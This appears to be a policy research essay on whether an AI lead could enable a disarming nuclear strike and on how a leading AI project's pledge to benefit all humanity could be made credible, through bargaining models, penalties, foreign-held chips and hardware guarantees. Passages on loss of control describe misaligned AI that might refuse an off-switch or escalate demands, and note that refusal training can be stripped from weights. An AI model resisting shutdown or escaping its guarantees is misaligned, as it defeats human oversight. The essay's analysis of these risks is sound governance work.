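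Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the ocean is noisy. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones, but Winter-Levy expects navies to respond with jamming and with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

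Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed. AI is well suited to picking a vehicle out of a mass of satellite images, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training. Winter-Levy says AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. But a country can counter this cheaply and without advanced AI by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or making the real ones drive faster.

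Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way to stop retaliation. Leaders can shelter in bunkers 700 metres down, but their orders still have to reach the weapons. Fearon replies that states can cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and protect radio orders with random codes printed on paper. He also thinks the damage from a cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

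The remaining option is to intercept the missiles. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, stopping one warhead with 99 per cent confidence takes six interceptors, so the 44 are enough for about seven warheads. A single submarine can carry as many as 200. Stopping all 200 with the same confidence would take about 2,600 interceptors, even if the submarine released no decoys. A country that lost faith in its missiles could also deliver bombs in other ways. Fearon mentions smuggling them in along drug-trafficking routes or releasing underwater drones near ports. American missile defence appears to be part of the reason Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

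The attacker needs nearly all of these tasks to succeed at the same moment, so being good at each one is not enough. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines at sea, it sinks all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent for each, it misses at least one about one time in ten, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

Nobody could check the odds of a successful strike on a rival's nuclear weapons in advance, because an attacker cannot rehearse against the real target. Fearon does not see how even AGI could estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps must all go right. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any possible computer. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials announced that an AI had located every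 Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons without proof that it was true.

These arguments make a disarming strike look very unlikely as long as the target has time to respond. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progresses faster than other states can adapt. If it does, windows of vulnerability could open. A rival would see the leader putting new sensors in the ocean or building a missile shield, but it might see nothing if the leader became much better at analysing intelligence it already collects. Even then, he thinks, armies would need time to test the new methods and change their plans, which gives the rival some protection.

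Fearon's argument is also mostly about conquest, but a rival could lose a great deal without being conquered. He accepts that AI could help its first users seize less vital territory. He does not know whether one side might learn to find every hostile intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks, but if it did, the effect on conventional war could be large, at least for a while. Such losses matter in his older bargaining model, where a declining state fears worse terms even when nobody plans to invade.

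### Cheaper weapons as a way around deterrence

The most developed argument on the other side is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that finding submarines and shooting down missiles have always been physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country to develop and build, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

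That country could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and lasers can reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could follow the submarines that the satellites find. Around 100,000 interceptors in orbit, plus thousands on the ground, would shoot down missiles launched by any forces that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

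Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would be a surprise one in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. Only a handful of targets' locations would be unknown. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a response.

Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving than tenfold. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for free, the remaining costs would still be about a third to a half of today's total. A tenfold cut would also require eliminating most manufacturing costs. Pimpale gives reasons to think some of them could be eliminated. For example, a star tracker,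 which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because makers spread the cost of design and testing over few units.

The interceptor example requires an even larger change, with the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, and at present accuracy, stopping each warhead takes several interceptors. However, the attacker would need to intercept only the missiles that survive its first strike.

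The plan also requires an AI lead that lasts for years or keeps growing. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build these forces after gaining a sufficient lead. If the follower reaches the same level of AI seven months later, it can begin work on countermeasures long before the satellites and interceptors are ready. Pimpale expects the leader could improve its weapons faster than the other side could adapt, but he concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence against retaliation. A worried state can also disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea well before it has comparable AI.

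### The shift a rival expects

Because a rival acts on the shift it expects, even a modest probability of a large shift can matter. In the running example, the rising side would win a war with probability 0.4 today. Suppose the rival thinks AI will either raise that probability to 0.95 or leave it unchanged. If the rival's losses from war would equal 4 per cent of everything in dispute, it does better to attack once it puts the chance of the large shift above 9 per cent. If its losses would equal 20 per cent, the threshold is 17 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is 44 per cent. A government persuaded by Fearon's doubts that disarmament is improbable could therefore still have a reason to attack, provided it believed its losses would stay small.

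Mueller accordingly gives more weight to what leaders believe about AI than to how close AGI really is. Their beliefs will rest on poor evidence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also not know that an opponent has already compromised its forces in a secret cyberattack, so two governments might each enter a war expecting to win. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, thinks that a long period of such ambiguity is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety and security.

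A government could overestimate or underestimate a competitor's AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes similar mistakes about AI in nuclear forces, with "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. A government that dismisses superintelligence as fiction will not attack, but it may also neglect the decoys and submarine patrols on which Fearon's reassurance depends. That neglect could open a real window of vulnerability.

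A rival that overrates AI might attack a project that was never going to disarm it. Fearon objects to discussions that assume AI can do anything physics allows, because people can then answer every countermeasure by imagining a new power, such as brainwashing the officers who control the missiles. He argues that someone who reasons this way will end up wanting to destroy all AI work everywhere. He adds that racing for such powers would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

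Overestimating AI could also do harm even if no one attacks an AI project. Pimpale expects that states which believe their deterrent is weakening will build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled incoming American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors.

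## What a pledge to serve all of humanity changes for rivals

How much a rival fears a power shift depends on what it expects the leader to do with the power. Living with a leader that shared its wealth and left other countries alone might be better for the rival than going to war. Supporters of a pledge to serve all of humanity mostly argue that such a future would be good for everyone. The rival also has to judge whether the leader would bring it about.

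### Why inclusion might remove a motive to fight

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was an early attempt to design an AI that people would have no reason to fight over. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people were wiser. Under the later definition in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. The programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's, and humanity could use this procedure to replace it with a better one.

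One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could build a working superintelligence but were afraid of ruining the future by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so it would be more useful to tell him to distrust his present opinions and work out what the whole world would want on reflection. He would give them the same advice, so they should follow it too. Projects with opposite values might then build much the same AI.

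Even after setting aside every project whose builders simply wanted to rule, Yudkowsky said he did not know whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight over. The programmers would have to choose a method for working out humanity's wishes, and different methods might lead to different futures. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. Rival governments would care a great deal about who got that job. Yudkowsky preferred that his hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers go on expecting Islam to triumph, so that they would "not be tempted to meddle". This kind of agreement depends partly on each side's confidence that everyone else will eventually adopt its views.

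Other arguments for inclusion are about money. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a catastrophe, so in fairness she should also share the benefits. They calculate that if the world economy doubled about six times, to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A state that became extremely rich could transform life in poor countries by giving away 0.1 per cent of its income, so whether it gave anything would matter much more than how much it gave.

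Bostrom and colleagues also see sharing as a kind of insurance. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, most parties would gain from agreeing to split the proceeds, because a first fortune is worth more than a second. They think most people value power similarly, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. This argument weakens once one project is clearly ahead, because the leader then has less to gain from the agreement.

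*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting rivals buy shares in the leading project before it succeeds. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy stock, with any single country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. Rivals would then have an alternative to "desperate acts of sabotage". Bostrom thinks ordinary shares might reassure them more than talk of unimaginable future wealth, since investors already understand shares and courts already protect them. But in his example, the shares open to everyone carry one vote each, while another class, which could go to founders, carries 1,000, so a rival might receive a large part of the profits but have little control. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, versions of the model with several companies would not differ much from the present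 situation, and Bostrom intends the model as a temporary arrangement.

OpenAI states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It commits to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

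In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), added that the company would resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. In June, OpenAI (2026) repeated the promise about power in its public policy agenda. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman emphasises access for users rather than a variety of competing providers, which would let OpenAI remain a central supplier. A foreign government might welcome the access and still worry about depending on a supplier that could cut it off. Neither the charter nor Altman's principles explain what OpenAI would do if the US government wanted to use its AI against another state.

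### A game between leader and rival

Patell and Guest model the rival's decision as a three-step game. The leader is either aggressive, meaning it would gain from using its dominance against the rival, or restrained, meaning it would not. Only the leader knows which it is.

1. The leader sends a signal that it will show restraint.
2. The rival sees the signal, then attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
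3. If the rival waits, the leader becomes dominant and either exploits its position or refrains.

Suppose that an attack lowers each side's payoff by 20, and that betrayal lowers the rival's payoff by 100 and raises an aggressive leader's by 50. If the signal is a pledge that the leader can make or break without penalty, the results are as follows.

| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
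|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rival waits, leader refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, leader exploits its position | 0 | 50 | −100 |

Let b be the betrayal probability, the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will use its power against it. Let c be the cost of attacking and L the loss from betrayal. If the rival waits, it loses L with probability b and otherwise loses nothing, so waiting is worth −bL on average. Attacking is worth −c. The rival therefore waits only if −bL is at least −c, which means

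b ≤ c/L

With c at 20 and L at 100, the rival tolerates a 20 per cent chance of betrayal. In the game, an attack always stops the project. Attacking would be less attractive if it might fail.

A kept pledge spares the rival a loss of 100, but the rival learns very little from hearing the pledge. If only restrained leaders made it, the rival would trust any leader that pledged and attack any that stayed silent. An aggressive leader would then get −20 by staying silent and 50 by pledging, so it would pledge too. An aggressive leader has more to gain from preventing an attack than a restrained leader does, because it also gets the chance to dominate.

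If the rival initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive, and both kinds of leader always make the pledge, its estimate stays at 30 per cent and it attacks. If an aggressive leader would make the pledge 95 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 29 per cent. It would fall to 20 per cent or lower only if the rival believed that an aggressive leader would stay silent at least 42 per cent of the time. A leader may still need to make the pledge, since silence would look suspicious when everyone else is promising restraint. Patell and Guest use the same game to study costly signals.

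### How a sincere pledge could fail

Even a rival certain of the leader's present restraint may attack, because it cares about what the leader will do once dominant. Patell and Guest show that such a rival will attack if it puts the chance of a later change above c/L, or 20 per cent in the example. They argue that the leader could change because the people in charge may come to want different things as dominance becomes achievable, or because other people may take over.

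Nobody in government has ever held power of this kind. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other states can resist or punish it, so its current behavior may be a poor guide to what it would do without those constraints. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst for this reason. A country's long record of restraint would reassure them less than usual if its leaders had never been able to abandon it safely.

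A leader might also coerce its rivals while believing it was keeping its promise. Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to take drastic action if nothing else would prevent a global catastrophe, and their examples include intensive worldwide surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous technology. A leader could sincerely decide that humanity's safety required shutting down a rival's laboratories, but the rival would still lose its independence. Altman allows for a milder conflict of this sort when he imagines periods in which OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

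A pledge about lasting dominance may have to last through many changes of leadership, and new leaders may not feel bound by what their predecessors said. Suppose each change brings a 5 per cent chance of a leader who would break the pledge. The chance that at least one new leader would break it is about 19 per cent after four changes. After five it is 23 per cent, which is more than the rival in the example will tolerate.

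OpenAI has already reworded its commitments several times. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 the company cut the statement to a single sentence, changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" and dropped any mention of safety. Gioino (2026) connects the dropped safety language to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, with investors on the board who receive a share of its profits. *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (Euronews, 2026) reports that AGI is less central in Altman's principles than in the 2018 charter. The principles also leave out the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is ahead.

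None of this narrowed the group that OpenAI says it will benefit, and Altman promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change. But a government deciding whether to tolerate the project would need more than notice of the next change, because by then it might be too late to act.

### When the company does not decide

A company could keep every promise it made and still lose control of its AI to the state. American officials already have many ways to direct private firms without owning them. Bostrom describes how the US government controls defence contractors as their main customer, places its own employees in their factories, and can use the Defense Production Act to make them put its orders first. He thinks AGI companies may be easier targets for nationalisation than defence firms because their profits could be enormous, they would employ few people, and the public might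 blame them for mass unemployment.

The government that took over would not have made the company's pledge. It would also answer only to Americans, who make up about 4.2 per cent of the people the pledge covers. Bostrom doubts that even Americans could count on controlling such a project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president.

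To make a takeover less likely, Bostrom would have the US government promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. He would also spread ownership among powerful people, who would then have a personal interest in protecting the company. But this moves part of the commitment problem from the company to the government, which could break its promise once the AI became valuable enough. The government could also disappoint foreign shareholders without seizing anything, by leaving them their dividends but forbidding the company to sell them its best systems.

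### When the leader does not decide

The leader's pledge is worthless if the leader cannot control its own AI. Because of this danger, Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that worrying about whose values a project intended to serve was a distraction. He expected that a superintelligence built by al-Qaeda would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and he feared that well-meaning university researchers would make an equally fatal mistake. His own inclusive design would be especially hard to get right. Arbital presents it as something to attempt only if one is extremely confident of being able to make an AI actually pursue complicated goals.

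Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to this danger, with AI itself as the rising power. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would no more need to bargain with us than we need to bargain with ants.

These AIs would probably keep getting stronger as developers gave them more data and computing power, and some new abilities might appear suddenly. Goldstein concludes that humanity could not trust them to keep a bargain made today. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and one that humans allowed to improve itself could demand more later.

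A leader could thus be the rising side in its dealings with a rival and the declining side in its dealings with its own AI. It might then be unable to deliver the share of benefits it had offered the rival. Suppose the rival sees a 15 per cent chance that the leader will lose control of its AI and, if the leader keeps control, a 10 per cent chance that it will betray the pledge. If the rival would lose 100 in either case, its total risk is 23.5 per cent, which is enough to make it attack in the example. Even if the rival fully trusted the leader's intentions, the risk would fall only to 15 per cent.

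Attacking the leading project would not necessarily remove the risk of losing control of AI. A rival building similar AI could still lose control of its own system. If the rival would keep racing after the attack, its fear of losing control is a reason to restrain both projects, but a weak reason to destroy only the leader's.

### Whether a rival government would want the pledge kept

In the game, a rival loses nothing if the leader keeps its pledge. That may be true for the rival's citizens, who could become richer and healthier, but its government might lose power. Bostrom concedes that many people and organisations want "positional" goods, such as being the strongest or having the highest status. A leader cannot give these to everyone, however rich it becomes.

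Bostrom also admits that rivals might run their own AGI projects even if they owned a lot of American stock and trusted the United States to respect their ownership. Their shares would not protect their strategic position if the United States restricted exports of the best AI. He hopes investment would make competing projects smaller or less urgent. He also hopes rivals might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

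An authoritarian government would have further reason for concern. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the wishes of a head of state would count for no more than those of any other citizen. OpenAI aims to put powerful AI in everyone's hands, which would include the government's critics. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or the wider elite. A regime might want its own AI for this kind of rule, which an inclusive AI would make harder.

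The threshold changes once a kept pledge has a cost. Let K be what the rival government would lose even if the leader kept its word. Waiting then costs it K with probability 1 − b and L with probability b, so it waits only if

b ≤ (c − K)/(L − K)

If K, the government's loss from a kept pledge, is 10, the highest probability of betrayal the government will tolerate falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If K is more than 20, the government prefers to attack even when it trusts the leader completely. If the government would instead gain 30 from a kept pledge, K is −30 and it will tolerate up to a 38 per cent chance of betrayal.

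Foreign investment might turn a loss into a gain for some of a rival's decision-makers. Bostrom points out that members of its political and economic elite could own shares personally. This would help most in a country where they could expect to keep their wealth after losing office, and would do little to reassure a ruler who expected prison.

A narrower promise might suit a rival government better. The United States has publicly pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Patell and Guest cite the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. They propose that the leader commit not to threaten another country's survival. This would not require the leader to give that country's citizens an equal voice, or even a share of the profits. A promise to serve everyone could conflict with that commitment, for example if citizens wanted AI services that their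 government had banned. The leader would then have to decide whether "all of humanity" meant people or the states that govern them.

### How much trust is enough

These problems would be severe for a rival that was sure the leader would become dominant. Patell and Guest expect real rivals to be less certain, and a rival that thinks the leader might never become dominant can tolerate more doubt about the leader's intentions.

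Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will become dominant if nobody interferes. Leaving aside loss of control and any cost of a kept pledge, the rival suffers betrayal only if the leader both gains dominance and misuses it. It therefore waits if

q × b ≤ c/L

In the example, a rival that thinks the chance of dominance is 50 per cent will wait unless it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 40 per cent. If it thinks the chance of dominance is 20 per cent or less, it will wait even if it is certain that a dominant leader would betray it.

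A small gain in trust can then be enough to prevent an attack. The rival in the earlier example, which sees a 30 per cent chance of betrayal, waits as long as it puts the chance of dominance below about 67 per cent. If progress at the leader's laboratories raises that figure to 80 per cent, the rival attacks unless its estimate of the chance of betrayal falls to 25 per cent. Patell and Guest think sustained diplomacy could provide some evidence to lower that estimate. Officials may be lying about their intentions, but years of contact with them are still more informative than a single declaration.

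The pledge may not have to last forever either. Patell and Guest note that if a rival expects to catch up in AI, or to gain some other strategic advantage, within a few years, it needs to trust the leader only until the balance changes. If each change of leadership carried a 5 per cent risk, for example, the rival would face much less risk if the pledge had to survive one change rather than five.

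Partial trust is less likely to prevent an attack when the rival would lose little by attacking. If the rival would lose only 5 through sabotage and puts the chance of dominance at 80 per cent, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is about 6 per cent or lower. Enough reassurance to prevent an air strike might not prevent a cyberattack.

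## Ways to make a leader's pledge binding

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Until they do, each has to take the other's word. A leader's pledge to serve all of humanity has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 20 per cent, and a promise the leader can break without penalty barely changes the rival's estimate.

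Patell and Guest consider two ways to make a leader's pledge binding. The leader can accept a penalty for breaking the pledge or give up the means of breaking it.

### Costs the leader pays either way

A costly signal is an act that shows or changes a government's intentions because it carries a cost. Fearon described two kinds in 1997. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) argued that there had to be four, since a government can bear the cost now or later, and that cost may or may not depend on what it does afterwards.

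| Signal | When the leader pays | If it keeps the pledge | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | The money is gone anyway | Expensive research on making AI follow published rules |
| Installment cost | Later | It still has to pay | An inspection programme that runs for decades |
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the payment back | Valuable assets deposited with a third party |

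A leader could try to show good faith by destroying some of its own wealth, a sunk cost. A restrained leader would lose 20 in an attack, so it would sacrifice up to 20 to prevent one. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 70, because avoiding the attack saves it 20 and then lets it gain 50 through dominance. An aggressive leader would make any sacrifice that a restrained leader would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it. Requiring a larger sacrifice does not help. At 40, a restrained leader would rather suffer the attack, and only an aggressive leader could still benefit from making the sacrifice.

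The payment also has no effect on what the leader does later. An aggressive leader that has spent 15 ends up with 35 if it exploits its position and −15 if it refrains. Research on obedient AI has a further weakness as a signal. Patell and Guest point out that developers and governments want AI to follow its rules anyway, so a rival cannot tell how much of the spending is meant to reassure it.

Installment costs fail for the same reason. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Quek estimates that a base with 20 warheads would cost about $260 million a year to maintain, on top of the cost of building it. An aggressive leader would again be more willing than other leaders to take on such an expense to reassure its rivals, and it might stop paying once it was dominant. Quek observes that an installment the government can cancel creates a new commitment problem, which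 may require some other penalty to solve.

Spending money can make a threat to fight credible because the government that cares more about a disputed territory gains more from scaring its opponent off, so it will pay more than a bluffer would. Spending doesn't make a promise of restraint credible in the same way, because a leader that means to break its word gains more from being believed than one that means to keep it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made a country seem more resolved. If officials react to promises as they do to threats, an expensive gesture could reassure a rival even though it isn't good evidence that the leader will keep its promise.

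### Penalties for breaking the pledge

Tying hands works differently because the leader is penalised only if it exploits its position. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 50 or more, an aggressive leader has nothing to gain by breaking it. Both kinds of leader then make the pledge and keep it. The rival still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive, but it no longer needs to know which kind it faces. In general, the penalty has to be at least as large as the leader's gain from using its dominance.

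The same condition holds for reducible costs, where the leader deposits the 50 in advance. A deposit avoids the need to collect a fine from a country too powerful to punish. But in Patell and Guest's version of the game, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so the leader has to trust the rival to some degree.

An aggressive leader that gains 50 from betrayal would still be 20 ahead after a penalty of 30, so the penalty would not deter it. But a real rival would not know exactly how much the leader stood to gain. If the rival thinks an aggressive leader is equally likely to gain 20 or 50, a penalty of 30 prevents half of the betrayals it expects. Its estimate of the chance of betrayal falls from 30 to 15 per cent, which is low enough for it to wait.

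Patell and Guest warn that tying hands can fail if a restrained leader might later turn aggressive. In their model, though, a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking the pledge would still restrain the leader after that change. The danger is a successor who values dominance more than anyone expected when setting the penalty.

Penalties can also show which leaders are aggressive, but only in special circumstances. Suppose an aggressive leader fears that the rival might build powerful AI of its own if the leader doesn't use its dominance, and counts this danger as a loss of 30. If the penalty is 80, the leader loses 30 whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it, but only 20 if the rival attacks, so it refuses to make the pledge. The rival infers from the refusal that the leader is aggressive, and attacks.

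Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. All four signals made the threat more credible when their cost was 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. When the cost was 2, only signals that let the country recover the money by carrying out the threat made it more credible. This suggests that deposits could help make a pledge credible, but the participants were judging a threat, and no one in the scenario stood to gain lasting power over everyone else.

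### Why the penalty may be too small

The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a loss of reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign sanctions might not hurt a dominant leader either. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough without other measures.

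The United States could make breaking a pledge politically harder by giving Congress more say over the use of force, but its existing laws and past proposals leave large gaps. A 2014 bill, which never passed, would have required the president to consult Congress before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. The bill might not have covered a first strike by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Under existing law, the president can limit the report on a covert operation to a small group of congressional leaders and renew that restriction every 180 days.

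Patell and Guest suggest closing such gaps, appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress fuller reports on secret AI weapons. They add that new rules for these weapons could alarm a rival by leading it to think the weapons are coming.

Financial penalties also deter less if AI makes the leader much richer. A deposit worth 5 per cent of national output today would be worth only 0.5 per cent after tenfold growth. The leader could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or offer as collateral something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts Patell and Guest suggest.

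### Chips held abroad

A deposit needs a return date, and an aggressive leader could wait until then to break its pledge. The arrangement could instead return the assets long after the leader reached a given level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Patell and Guest's more promising idea is for the leader to deposit something it can use without ever getting it back. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. If the United States broke its pledge, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

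Rivals could check this arrangement more easily than most, because inspectors can count chips in a building. To escape the penalty, the leader would have to recapture the chips or build enough others at home. Recapturing them would be hard if the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on a rival, since the leader would then have to strike the host and the rival at once. The penalty would apply whichever AI the leader was running, but it would shrink if later systems needed far fewer chips. The host could also seize the chips for reasons of its own.

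### Assets that lock after a first strike

A penalty could also take effect without any government deciding to impose it. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut the power to crucial military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike, an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

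A false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival would have a motive to forge evidence of a strike because this would disable the leader's forces. An override would protect against false alarms, but a dominant leader could use it to escape punishment.

Rivals would need access to the leader's most sensitive sites to confirm that the switches worked. They would also need to know that the leader had no data centres without switches, and no new AI that could do without the data centres that had them. The device could also treat building such an AI as a violation, but it would first have to detect the work.

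### AI that cannot or will not help

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes betrayal difficult or impossible. For example, the leader might build AI that can't do dangerous things such as design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. This would take deliberate effort, because such abilities tend to appear as a system becomes more generally capable. The leader could also build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other countries, even when its operators ask.

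The United States could have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave, and train its AI to refuse instructions that violate it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a related proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for "treaty-following AI", which would obey its users except when an instruction violated a particular treaty. Before acting, it would use some of its computing time to work out whether the treaty allowed the action. Both approaches assume that the AI can recognise a violation and will then refuse, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

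Rivals could not tell from the published rules how the AI behaves. They would have to test it and then confirm that the government was using the version they had tested. The leader would also hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who holds them can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. Patell and Guest propose public procedures for changing the rules, audits if anyone removes a guarantee, and strict limits on access to unrestricted versions. These measures would work mainly by tying the leader's hands, because they would make a change slower and more embarrassing.

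Even an AI that always refused to design weapons could produce science that people then used to design them. Preventing this would mean restricting a lot of useful research.

The leader could also use its AI to build a successor without the guarantee. In principle, each system could refuse to help build a successor unless that successor had the same guarantee and would require it of the next. Nobody knows how to make this refusal last through many generations. The leader's researchers might also use an older system, or no AI at all, to build one without the guarantee.

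*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms that could help detect forbidden research. Inspectors could monitor the computing power researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can currently advance the frontier. Monitoring these experts will reveal less as AI does more of the research.

### Chips that enforce the rules

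Restrictions built into hardware would be harder to remove than those trained into a model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke an agreed rule. The leader could stop cooperating at any moment if the processor only provided proof, whereas a processor that enforced the rule would keep blocking those computations even after the leader changed its mind. The rule could also cover future models if they ran on these chips.

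A rival would have to trust the processor, but has reason to be suspicious. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that hostile blocs could each supply a processor, with the chip shutting down if the two disagreed. This might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

Inspectors could also test a random sample of the finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting a single one. That might be good enough against secret large-scale training, which takes many chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, which the thief could then run on unrestricted chips.

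Governments must also choose which rule to enforce. Aarne and Petrie consider a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Governments can ban the technologies they foresee, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972, though the United States withdrew from that treaty thirty years later. Unforeseen technologies are harder to ban, because inspectors might have to monitor all of a country's research. By the time a new threat appeared, a rival would also be much weaker economically and have less to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that the rival might use its leverage earlier, to stop the leader from getting so far ahead.

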